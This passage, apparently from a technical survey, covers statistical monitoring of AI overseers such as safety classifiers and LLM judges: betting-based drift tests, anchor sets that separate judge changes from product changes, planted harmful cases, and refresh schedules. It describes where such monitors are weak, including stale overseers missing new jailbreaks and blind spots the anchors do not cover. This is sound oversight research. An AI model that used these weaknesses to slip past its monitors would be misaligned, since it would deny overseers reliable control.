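If each week's test uses all the data so far instead of only the new batch, false alarms still accumulate, but more slowly, because the tests share data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated up to 1,000 observations and recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as each one arrived. The bound should have been wrong 10% of the time, but it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

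This also affects the Drift Detection Method. Gama and colleagues describe its warning and drift levels as 95% and 99% confidence, but those confidence levels hold for a single check, and the method checks after every label.

A developer could divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the 52 tests, giving each a rate of about 0.1%. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%, but each test then needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections make the tests much less sensitive because they ignore the overlap between successive checks.

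### Betting that the overseer is getting worse

A newer approach allows a check after every label without increasing the total risk of a false alarm. Imagine a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets that an overseer's error rate is above some limit $\varepsilon$. For each label, let $z_i$ be 1 if the verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. The bettor chooses the size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, before seeing the label. After $t$ labels, the bettor's wealth is

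$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big).$$

If the chance of an error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, no betting strategy makes money on average. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the error rate is too high. Statisticians call a wealth process of this kind an e-process. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a bettor can get rich by luck:

$$P\big(M_t\ge 1/\delta\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\delta.$$

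With $\delta=0.05$, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the betting lasts. If many bettors each stopped on reaching 20 dollars and more than 5% of them got there, their average wealth would be above one dollar, which is impossible in a game that makes no money on average. A developer can therefore check the wealth after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20 dollars.

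With a limit of 10% and a constant bet of 10/9, each wrong verdict doubles the bettor's wealth and each right one reduces it by a ninth. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average change is zero, since $0.1\times 2+0.9\times\tfrac{8}{9}=1$.

| Label | Verdict | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | Right | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Wrong | 2 | 1.78 |
| 3 | Right | 0.89 | 1.58 |
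| 4 | Right | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2 | 2.81 |
| 6 | Wrong | 2 | 5.62 |

Two more wrong verdicts in a row would bring the wealth to 22.5 and set off the alarm.

The delay depends mainly on how far the error rate is above the limit. If the true rate is $q$ and the bettor chooses the best constant bet for it, the alarm takes roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

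labels. With the same limit of 10%, that is about 67 labels at an error rate of 20%, 245 at 15% and 5,500 at 11%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that larger rises in error lead to shorter delays.

A constant bet does badly if the overseer starts out accurate. At an error rate of 5%, the bettor in this example would typically have less than a thousandth of a dollar left after 100 labels, and would have to win back the losses before raising an alarm. Practical methods therefore adjust the bet as labels arrive.

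### Tracking the average error

Podkopaev and Ramdas were the first to build a monitor of this general kind for harmful shifts in a deployed model. Instead of tracking wealth directly, they compute a confidence bound that remains valid however often someone checks it. If $U_0$ is an upper bound on the model's original error rate and $L_t$ a lower bound on its average error since deployment, the alarm goes off when

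$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the rise that the developer will tolerate. The developer chooses the maximum chance of ever getting a false alarm. The guarantee requires independent cases and a penalty for mistakes that has a fixed maximum, but it makes no assumption about how the data change.

The original error rate must also be estimated from labels, and uncertainty in that estimate delays the alarm. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labels for the estimate and tolerated a rise of five percentage points. The estimate had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the average error had to rise about 7.5 points above the estimate before an alarm was possible.

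Averaging over the whole deployment can also hide a recent change. If an overseer's error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 labels and 15% after that, its average error rate doesn't pass 10% until another 10,000 labels have arrived. A developer can avoid this by regularly starting new tests, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Adding cheap predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels by adding many labels from another model. They use the human labels to correct the other model's bias:

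$$\text{estimated error}=\text{model-labelled error on unlabelled cases}+\big(\text{human-labelled error}-\text{model-labelled error}\big)\ \text{on labelled cases}.$$

Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 new cases. On 100 further cases that people have also labelled, its labels imply 11% and the human labels 9%. Subtracting the two-point difference from 12% gives an estimate of 10%. The estimate is right on average even if the other model is poor, because the human labels correct its bias. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

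Zhang and colleagues used one human-style label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In one test, a small language model answered questions from existing benchmarks, and from step 200 they added questions that a different model had got wrong. The average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone and at about step 500 with predictions added. When GPT-4.1 supplied the predictions, the alarm came at about step 450, a delay around a third shorter than with labels alone.

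In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with labels alone and step 760 with predictions. Schirmer and colleagues' method, which used no new labels, raised no alarm during the test.

These gains are useful but modest. The developer still needs a random sample of correct labels at every step, and the tests allowed a total false-alarm rate of 25%, which is high for a system that triggers expensive retraining. The tests also used artificial changes, and none of the models tested was an overseer.

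To apply the method to an overseer, a developer could use a stronger judge to supply the predicted labels. If that judge still follows an old policy, the human labels will correct its mistakes on average, which no label-free detector can do. But the alarm may then come later than with human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues show that adding predictions widens the possible range of each estimate, so the predictions must be accurate enough to offset this.

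### Tracking the current error

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting formula to test the current error rate instead of the average since deployment. Each bet is based on recent results and is zero while the recent error rate is below the limit, so the bettor loses little during a long period of good performance. The method doesn't require cases to be independent, but it needs the correct label after every decision.

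They compared this test with a plain average of recent errors, which raises an alarm as soon as it exceeds the limit. Both the limit and the allowed false-alarm rate were 10%. The table shows results for a window of 50 steps. Each experiment covered about 100 versions of a model with different thresholds, and they repeated it 50 times.

| Data | Labels per step | Betting test: average delay in steps | Plain average: average delay in steps | Versions on which the plain average raised too many false alarms |
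|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos with a growing share of outliers | 1 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Photos with a growing share of outliers | 10 | 176 | 68 | 4% |
| Photos with a growing share of outliers | 50 | 131 | 74 | 0% |
| Satellite images from later years | 1 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Ship turbines as they wear out | 1 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in these runs, although it was set to tolerate them in up to 10% of runs. This suggests that the test was more cautious than necessary and could have reacted sooner. The plain average looks faster partly because the researchers counted alarms raised before the limit was crossed as negative delays.

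Using more labels per step shortened the delay but took more labels in total. On the photos, the delay was 349 steps with one label per step, for a total of 349 labels, and 131 steps with 50 labels per step, for a total of 6,550. The extra labels may still be worthwhile if each day of bad oversight does serious harm.

The false-alarm guarantee applies to each version of the model separately. A developer who monitors 100 thresholds and reacts to any alarm will get false alarms at a higher rate than the stated one. The method also doesn't guarantee a maximum detection delay. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms where late detection would do more harm, which seems sensible for safety monitors.

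### When labels arrive late

Reviewers may take days or weeks to return a label, especially if a case needs an expert. Suppose they label 100 verdicts a day and each label takes 14 days to come back. The 390 labels in the first example take about four days to collect, so the alarm comes about 18 days after the change. A more sensitive detector could shorten only the four days of collection.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works with labels that arrive late and in batches. Before the Drift Detection Method signals a change, its warning level can also help by marking recent data that may be useful for retraining. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) combines six detectors and uses such a warning period to choose retraining data.

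While waiting for labels, a developer can use a label-free alarm to decide when to send reviewers more cases or ask them for quicker answers. Taking a larger sample doesn't invalidate the betting test, as long as the cases are still chosen at random and the bettor sets each bet before seeing the label.

Late labels are a worse problem when some kinds of case get labeled sooner than others. If most early labels come from users who appeal a block, they will reveal false alarms but almost no missed harm. A detector that treats these labels as a random sample could report a decline when nothing has changed, or miss a real one.

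### Finding rare harms

If one case in 1,000 is harmful, labeling 10,000 randomly sampled cases will turn up only about ten harmful ones. If the overseer caught eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true-positive rate would run from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to tell a good overseer from a bad one.

When harmful cases are rare, the overall error rate barely changes if a monitor starts missing more of them. In the first section's example, a monitor caught 95% of harmful cases and flagged 1% of harmless ones. If it caught only 75% of harmful cases, its overall error rate would rise by just 0.02 percentage points, about a fifth of the standard error after 10,000 labels. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* describes a version of the Drift Detection Method that tracks recall on the rarer class instead. Recall is a better measure for oversight, but measuring it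 still requires labelled harmful cases.

Stratified sampling finds more of the harmful cases the monitor missed. The developer divides traffic into groups by the overseer's score, labels a larger share of the suspicious groups, and weights the results by each group's actual share of traffic. The table applies this to a million cases from the same monitor, assuming that 40 of the 50 harmful cases the monitor missed scored just below the threshold.

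| Group | Cases | Harmful cases | Labels | Harmful cases expected among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,940 | 950 | 1,000 | 87 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Everything else | 969,060 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.04 |

With the same 10,000 labels, reviewers now find about 97 harmful cases instead of 10. They can estimate precision well and detect an increase in near misses.

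But they will almost certainly find no harmful cases in the largest group, and finding none among 4,000 labels is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 730 harmful cases there. If there were that many, the monitor would be catching only about 55% of all harm. A stale overseer is likely to give low scores to a new kind of attack, so stratifying by its scores directs labels away from those cases. User reports or scores from a different overseer can help the developer find suspicious cases that the monitor rates as harmless.

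A developer can also plant known harmful examples in live traffic and count how many the overseer flags. An overseer with a true-positive rate of 95% should catch about 190 of 200 planted cases, with a standard error of three. If the rate fell to 85%, it would catch about 170, a clear difference. Finding 200 natural harmful cases by random labelling would take about 200,000 labels.

Planted cases also test the rest of the process, such as whether an alarm reaches a reviewer and whether the reviewer recognizes the harm. Staff have to keep track of which cases are planted so that those cases don't distort statistics on real traffic or lead to action against a fictitious user.

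The result applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. If the people who wrote the overseer's training data also write the test cases, both may leave out the same attacks. Test cases can also become outdated, and an overseer may keep catching last year's jailbreaks while missing this year's. Adding recent incidents helps, but only covers those that someone has already discovered. Planted harmful cases also can't measure how often the overseer flags harmless requests, or how common harm is in real traffic, so a developer still needs labels on some randomly sampled traffic.

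## Did the system get worse, or did the judge change?

Suppose a judge has given a company's chatbot an average score of 0.80 for months, and in June the average falls to 0.72. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this the "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" and point out that a change in the software that reads the judge's verdicts can also change the score. If the company wrongly blames the chatbot, it rolls back a version that had not got worse, while if it wrongly blames the judge, users keep getting worse answers.

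### How often judges change

Companies usually pay to use a judge through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's model. Google Cloud's documentation page *model versions* lists Gemini model names that automatically redirect to each new stable version.

Providers may also change a model behind a fixed name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

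Many endpoints don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only ordinary text output and applies it to 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts to detect changes. Such tests can reveal a changed model or changed hardware, but not whether the judge's verdicts have changed.

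Different versions of a judge can score the same work very differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study moved the average score, by 19 to 133 points. The largest drop, 133 points, came between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that made that switch would have seen its scores fall by that much even if its pupils wrote as well as before. Two of the five changes raised scores, so newer judges aren't always stricter.

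### The anchor method

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some outputs and has people score them. These outputs and their human scores, called the anchor set, stay fixed. The judge scores the whole set once to measure its starting gap from the human scores. After that, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor for every few live items (every five in Li's main tests).

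Let $h(a)$ be the human score for anchor $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i(a)$ the judge's score when item $i$ arrives. The rescaled gap is

$$g_i=\frac{y_i(a)-h(a)+1}{2},$$

so 0.5 means agreement and a lower value means the judge is stricter than the people were. Let $g_0$ be the average gap at the start. A bettor like the one in the previous section bets that the gap has fallen, and each anchor multiplies the bettor's wealth by $1+\lambda_i(g_0-g_i)$. Another bettor bets that the gap has risen. If the judge scores five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, there are ten bettors. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, the anchor alarm goes off when any of them turns one dollar into 100.

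The main monitor tracks the judge's scores for live outputs and raises an alarm when they fall. The guard-window rule combines this alarm with the anchor alarm, using a waiting period of $W$ items. If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none". If the anchor alarm goes off, the verdict is "judge", unless the main alarm came more than $W$ items earlier. In all other cases, the verdict is "system".

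Changes in the product can't move the anchor scores, because the judge re-scores the same earlier outputs instead of new ones. Li proves that if only the product gets worse, the method returns a "judge" verdict no more often than the allowed false-alarm rate, whatever the guard window.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores a single quality and at first agrees with people on average, so $g_0=0.5$, but becomes stricter after item 15. With two bettors and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, each bettor needs 20 dollars to set off the alarm. If the one betting that the judge has become stricter always makes the largest allowed bet, $\lambda=2$, each anchor multiplies that bettor's wealth by $1+h-y$.

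| Live item | Human score | Judge's score | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.08 |
| 35 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 5.38 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 8.07 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 12.11 |
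| 50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 21.20 |

The main monitor uses the same judge, so live scores fall too. Suppose the main monitor's alarm goes off at item 35 and the anchor alarm at item 50. With a guard window of 20 items, the rule waits until item 55, so the anchor alarm arrives in time and the rule returns "judge". With a window of 10, the rule stops waiting at item 45 and wrongly returns "system".

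### Why the anchor test has to be faster

When the judge becomes stricter, the verdict is wrong if the main alarm goes off more than $W$ items before the other alarm. Li tested this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25, with a guard window of 50 items. With 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in none of 120 runs on chatbot replies. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it did so in 98 of 120.

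Making the main monitor more sensitive without re-scoring more anchors therefore causes more wrong verdicts. In another test, the share of judge changes blamed on the product rose from 7% to 33% when the main monitor used the judge on 30% of live items instead of 10%.

A longer guard window helps, but the team must then wait longer after a main alarm before concluding that the product is at fault. Waiting for 300 items might take a busy service minutes and a small one weeks.

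In the conclusion, Li mentions a guarantee that the method will rarely mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. The proof covers only the reverse error, mistaking a change in the product for a change in the judge. As the 98 wrong verdicts show, nothing limits the first error unless the anchors are fast enough.

### What the experiments found

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot replies and 1,498 summaries, using stored scores to simulate streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300. One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when two seemed to fit. The table shows the verdicts from 60 runs of each test, with a guard window of 300 items for the stricter prompt.

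| What changed | Chatbot replies: judge / system / none | Summaries: judge / system / none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 / 0 / 58 | 2 / 0 / 58 |
| Product got worse | 2 / 41 / 17 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| New judge model | 60 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 10 |
| Stricter prompt | 57 / 3 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| Stricter prompt and worse product | 53 / 7 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |

The 60 out of 60 result for the new model shows that the anchors can detect a small change, but it barely tests attribution. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it. Detection was also slow, taking about 500 live items, or 100 anchor scores.

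The stricter prompt is the most meaningful test of the rule, which attributed it correctly in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies. For summaries, Li reports 240 of 240, but the published table contains only 120 runs, all correct. The anchor alarm went off sooner on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more.

Li also compared the anchor test with a rolling z-test, which checks after every anchor whether the recent average gap differs from the original average at the 5% level. With 240 checks per stream, the z-test raised a false alarm on chatbot replies in 75% of streams where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. Li calls the z-test the industry default but cites no evidence for that. A Page–Hinkley test, tuned on extra data to limit false alarms, raised false alarms in 8% of streams but detected the new judge model in only 8% of runs.

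The system cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge on every item. Running a cheap judge on every item accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, running the strong judge on a sample of live items for 30, and the anchors for 20. On chatbot replies, the 300-item guard window raised the total to 68–71%. These figures exclude what people were paid to label the anchors. A version that cost 21% as much as using the strong judge on every item missed most declines in the product.

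Because Li reused stored scores, the same judge always gave an anchor the same score. Real judges' scores often vary from one call to the next, so the starting gap would be slightly wrong, and a test that runs long enough could report that error as a change.

### When the verdict misleads

A "judge" verdict means that the judge has changed, which is different from being less accurate. Since the human scores are frozen, they cancel out of any change in the average gap:

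$$\overline{(y_t-h)}-\overline{(y_0-h)}=\overline{y_t}-\overline{y_0}.$$

If a company changes its policy and nobody updates the judge, the judge becomes stale, but its scores on the anchors don't change. If someone then correctly updates the judge, the anchor alarm may go off because the judge now disagrees with labels based on the old policy. Li suggests relabelling the anchors periodically, which would at least show which version of the judge is closer to current policy.

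Detecting a change doesn't strictly require human labels. Sunkavalli compared the scores that two versions of a judge gave the same essays, and 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%. The smallest change required about 100 essays. Once a change is detected, human labels are still useful for deciding which version to trust.

The rule would also return "system" in some cases where nobody has made the product worse. Scores can fall because users have started asking harder questions, or because the unchanged judge misjudges a new kind of reply.

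The judge may also change only on cases that the anchors don't cover. If it becomes stricter on a new type of coding task and the anchors contain no such tasks, only the main alarm goes off, and the drop in scores looks like a fault in the product. Even when the anchors cover the affected cases, Li's test pools all topics. If a judge lowers its scores by 0.15 on one topic in six, the average falls by only 0.025, which would take a long time to detect.

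Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how well anchors represent other cases by having old and new judges score machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchors but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, so the anchors overstated the change. They understated it for GPT-5.5, which was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the other proposals.

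An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Gemma 4 was much stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. An update to another judge, Mistral-Small, left 93% of proposals' scores unchanged. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking, before comparing averages, whether the new judge still separates good proposals from bad ones and ranks them in a similar order. Their check takes about 200 calls to the judge.

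When the judge and the product change together, the rule returns only "judge". Li counts this as correct because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. But in 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on chatbot replies, the product had also become worse. A team that only fixes the judge would miss the decline, so it also needs to rescore recent outputs with a judge it trusts or have people label some of them.

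*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people at Netflix rated about 300 new explanations of film and series recommendations each week during tests, and how falling agreement between their ratings and the judge's led to retuning. New labels cover current cases, which old anchors may not, but falling agreement could come from a changed judge or from harder cases. Using new labels and old anchors together makes it easier to tell which. The paper also treats a lasting drop in the share of first drafts that pass the judge as a sign of a worse generator rather than a changed judge. That inference is weak, because a stricter judge would also reject more first drafts.

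### When the human graders change too

Comparing a judge with current human reviewers works best if the reviewers' standard stays the same. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which the reviewers and the judge share guidelines and reference labels. Over four and a half months, both came to agree more with expert auditors. Luo and Gao can't say why, because the guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training all changed over the same period.

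Later, the reviewers' labels stopped differing from the auditors'. Luo and Gao conclude that the reviewers' accuracy had become impossible to measure, not that it was perfect. When measured accuracy falls too far, Meta investigates both the reviewers and the judge instead of assuming either is at fault.

Reviewers can also adopt a judge's mistakes directly. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who check an AI system's proposed labels are biased towards accepting them, and that calibrating a judge on the results compounds the errors. Anchor labels should therefore come from people who haven't seen the judge's scores. Meta's first reviewers work this way, but the reviewers who settle disagreements see the judge's reasoning.

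Exam organisations test their human graders much as Li tests a judge. They give current graders a sample of old exam papers and compare the new scores with the old ones. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a report from the testing organisation ETS, found that two common comparisons, the share of identical scores and a t-test on the averages, can give misleading results unless the analysis accounts for how the exam papers were chosen.

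A developer can use the same method by asking today's reviewers to relabel a random sample of the anchor set without seeing the old labels. If their labels differ from the old ones but the judge's scores haven't changed, the human standard has probably changed, and the judge may be stale even though the anchor alarm never went off.

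## How can an overseer be refreshed, and when does refreshing do harm?

A developer can refresh an overseer in a few minutes by moving a threshold, or in several months by building a replacement. The right choice depends on what has changed. For example, a new threshold can restore a probe's alarm rate, but it can't make a judge apply a new policy. Any refresh can also make the overseer worse.

### Five ways to refresh an overseer

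The table lists the options roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Refresh | What it takes | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored or recent cases with known labels | Scores that have all moved up or down, or a change in how common harm is | A worse ranking of cases |
| Rewrite a judge's instructions | A new written policy or some labelled cases | A changed standard, or a new kind of case that the judge misreads | Skills the judge lacks |
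| Retrain on the overseer's own labels | Computing time | Slow changes in the inputs | A changed standard, or a sudden new kind of case |
| Retrain on new human labels | Reviewers' time, often for thousands of cases | Most changes in inputs or standards | Limits of the underlying model |
| Replace the overseer | A new model, new labels and a full round of tests | An overseer that is too weak or whose knowledge is too old | A policy that nobody has updated |

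After an update to the supervised model, a probe may need only a new threshold or realignment, while a reward model usually needs new comparisons of the current model's answers. Refreshes that take more work usually involve the simpler ones too. For example, retraining a classifier changes how its scores are distributed, so it also needs a new threshold.

### Rewriting a judge's instructions

A company that rents a judge model usually can't retrain it but can change its prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues built PromptOps to do this automatically. The system collects human ratings of conversations the judge has scored, decides when to revise the prompt, and chooses which ratings to learn from. It is meant to correct judge drift, the loss of agreement with people that can happen even if the judge model stays the same.

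They compared five ways of revising a prompt:

- GEPA has a language model study the judge's mistakes and propose rewrites. It keeps prompts that do best on different groups of cases, even if none of them is best overall.
- SIMBA adds a rule or changes the examples in the prompt, tests the result and repeats.
- Rubric Synthesis rewrites only the scoring guide. A stronger model drafts twelve versions, and the software keeps whichever does best out of those and the current one.
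- Simulated annealing leaves the instructions alone and looks for a better set of human-rated examples to show the judge. It changes one example at a time and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck.
- TPE (short for tree-structured Parzen estimator) also searches for examples, using earlier trials to estimate which sets are promising.

The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Each scored streams of 500 conversation turns, and the software revised the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After item 214, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated turns. The human rating of each turn stayed the same, so the change resembles label shift and doesn't test how well the methods handle a new policy.

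The table shows how much lower the revised judge's average error was than that of a judge with the original prompt, on one of three kinds of stream. Negative figures mean the revised judge did worse.

| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after it | After the refresh at item 265 | After the last refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
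| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 51% | −22% | −20% | 42% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 53% | 29% | 47% | 52% |

The revised prompts had roughly halved the error before the change, but some of them had become too specialized. In the worst case, even after another refresh, the judge's error was more than twice what it would have been with the original prompt.

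The choice of data may partly explain why the refresh at item 265 didn't help. The software drew its new examples from items 164 to 265, about half of which came from before the change. It then compared candidate prompts on items 96 to 163, all from before the change, which would favour a prompt suited to the old mix. Other methods had the same data and coped better, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, a developer should test a refreshed overseer on cases from after the change as well as before it.

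By the end of all three kinds of stream, every method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested for drift again outperformed the original prompt, though most had not regained their earlier advantage.

Using more tokens didn't reliably help. In tests without a change, a medium version of SIMBA used about 18.7 million tokens on the Gemma judge, or 37,000 per conversation turn. A larger version used 26.3 million and did no better. Only two of the 23 configurations balanced token use and accuracy well for both judges. Those two were versions of Rubric Synthesis, the method that suffered most just after the change.

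Kleinkop and colleagues also tried refreshing the prompt whenever the recent average error passed a limit. They tested this on the GPT judge with two methods and one kind of stream. Compared with the fixed schedule, the most responsive setting reduced the average error from 0.59 to 0.49 points for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for Rubric Synthesis.

That result doesn't clearly favour alarms over schedules, because the responsive setting also refreshed more often. It could revise the prompt as often as every 20 items, while the schedule allowed only six revisions. The alarm went off when the average error exceeded 0.4, and the judge's average error was above that even with all those refreshes, so the alarm probably went off often whether or not anything had changed. Refreshing every 20 items on a fixed schedule might have done as well. The experiment also supplied accurate human ratings immediately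 for every item, which few companies could afford.

### Fixed schedules and alarms

When the number of refreshes is limited, refreshing on a fixed schedule can work better than refreshing when an alarm goes off. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested a simple classifier on 10,000 artificial cases, with a change halfway through and a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after the change.

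| When the classifier retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detected a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often wasted its retraining budget. When retraining was quick, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. ADWIN, by contrast, often failed to react to gradual change. Alarms did better when the change kept recurring, but that difference could be due to chance.

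The threshold may also have been too low for a fair comparison. It triggered retraining when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%, although the normal rate was about 24%. With 200 cases, the measured rate has a standard error of three percentage points, so ordinary variation would often set off the alarm. Dasari chose the threshold by testing five candidates on a few streams, and it did not suit others. A team that chooses an alarm threshold using a few weeks of data could easily make the same mistake.

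Rare events make alarms harder to set. In 51 of 54 test settings on financial transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, the drift detector ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms before the change occurred.

Dasari also tested a classifier that learned a little from every case. With those small updates, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining. But the updates require the right answer immediately after each verdict, which overseers rarely get.

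*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports better results for a flexible approach when labels arrive late. Its software learns when to retrain, and it outperformed several simpler rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. Neither study tested an overseer of AI systems. A sensible compromise is to refresh on a schedule and let alarms trigger extra refreshes, which Dasari suggests but didn't test.

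How often to refresh depends on what retraining and mistakes cost, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues. In a simple version of the problem, each refresh costs $c$ and fully repairs the overseer. The weekly cost of its errors then grows by $a$ every week until the next refresh. Refreshing every $T$ weeks has an average weekly cost of

$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{aT}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}.$$

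If a refresh costs \$20,000 and the weekly cost of errors rises by \$1,600 every week, the best interval is five weeks. If the errors were 100 times as costly, the best interval would be half a week.

### A judge with a manual gate

Kong and colleagues designed a fuller maintenance process for the Netflix judges that check AI-written explanations of recommendations. Each week, people review roughly 300 explanations, including some that the judges passed at once, some that they passed after revision and some that they rejected. The sample favours new titles, where changes are likely to appear first.

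At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team then measures how well the judge and each person match the majority. If $M(J)$ is the judge's score on one of these measures and $M(H)$ the set of human scores, an alert goes off when

$$M(J)<\mathrm{mean}(M(H))-2\,\mathrm{sd}(M(H)).$$

This allows for weeks with difficult cases, when people also disagree more. But it lets the judge get worse if the raters become less consistent. If three raters score 90%, 92% and 94%, the judge needs at least 88%. If they score 80%, 88% and 96%, it needs only 72%.

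An alert starts a revision of the judge's instructions. People must approve the new version before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one so it can switch back. During a five-week test on tens of millions of Netflix members, the judge never fell below the limit, so the alert never triggered a revision. The design is useful, but the test provides no evidence about how well the automatic refresh works on live traffic.

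Offline tests show why a refresh needs a check before release. On one of the three criteria that every explanation must meet, in every round, revising the judge's instructions to correct wrong verdicts made it much worse at rejecting bad explanations. The software kept the version that scored best on separate validation data, which was almost the same as the original instructions. Revision worked better when it also corrected cases where the judge had rejected an explanation for the wrong reason.

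Keeping an old version of the overseer protects against a bad refresh but not against drift. If users or attackers have changed, the old version will be outdated too.

### The period of exposure

A stale overseer keeps making extra errors until a better version replaces it. This period includes the time it takes to notice the change, collect labels, retrain and test the overseer, and release it.

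Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful attempts a week and its classifier's miss rate suddenly rises from 0.2% to 5.5%. These were the rates for Piet and colleagues' fixed jailbreak detector at the start and end of their test. The classifier now misses 550 attempts a week instead of 20, or 530 more. The table shows how these add up if the repair takes six weeks.

| Stage | Weeks | Extra misses |
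|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 2 | 1,060 |
| Collecting labels | 2 | 1,060 |
| Retraining and testing | 1 | 530 |
| Releasing the new version | 1 | 530 |
| Total | 6 | 3,180 |

Here, retraining twice as fast would prevent 265 misses, while noticing the problem a week earlier would prevent 530. If the miss rate instead rose steadily over nine months, the classifier would miss about 10,000 extra attempts before the rate reached 5.5%.

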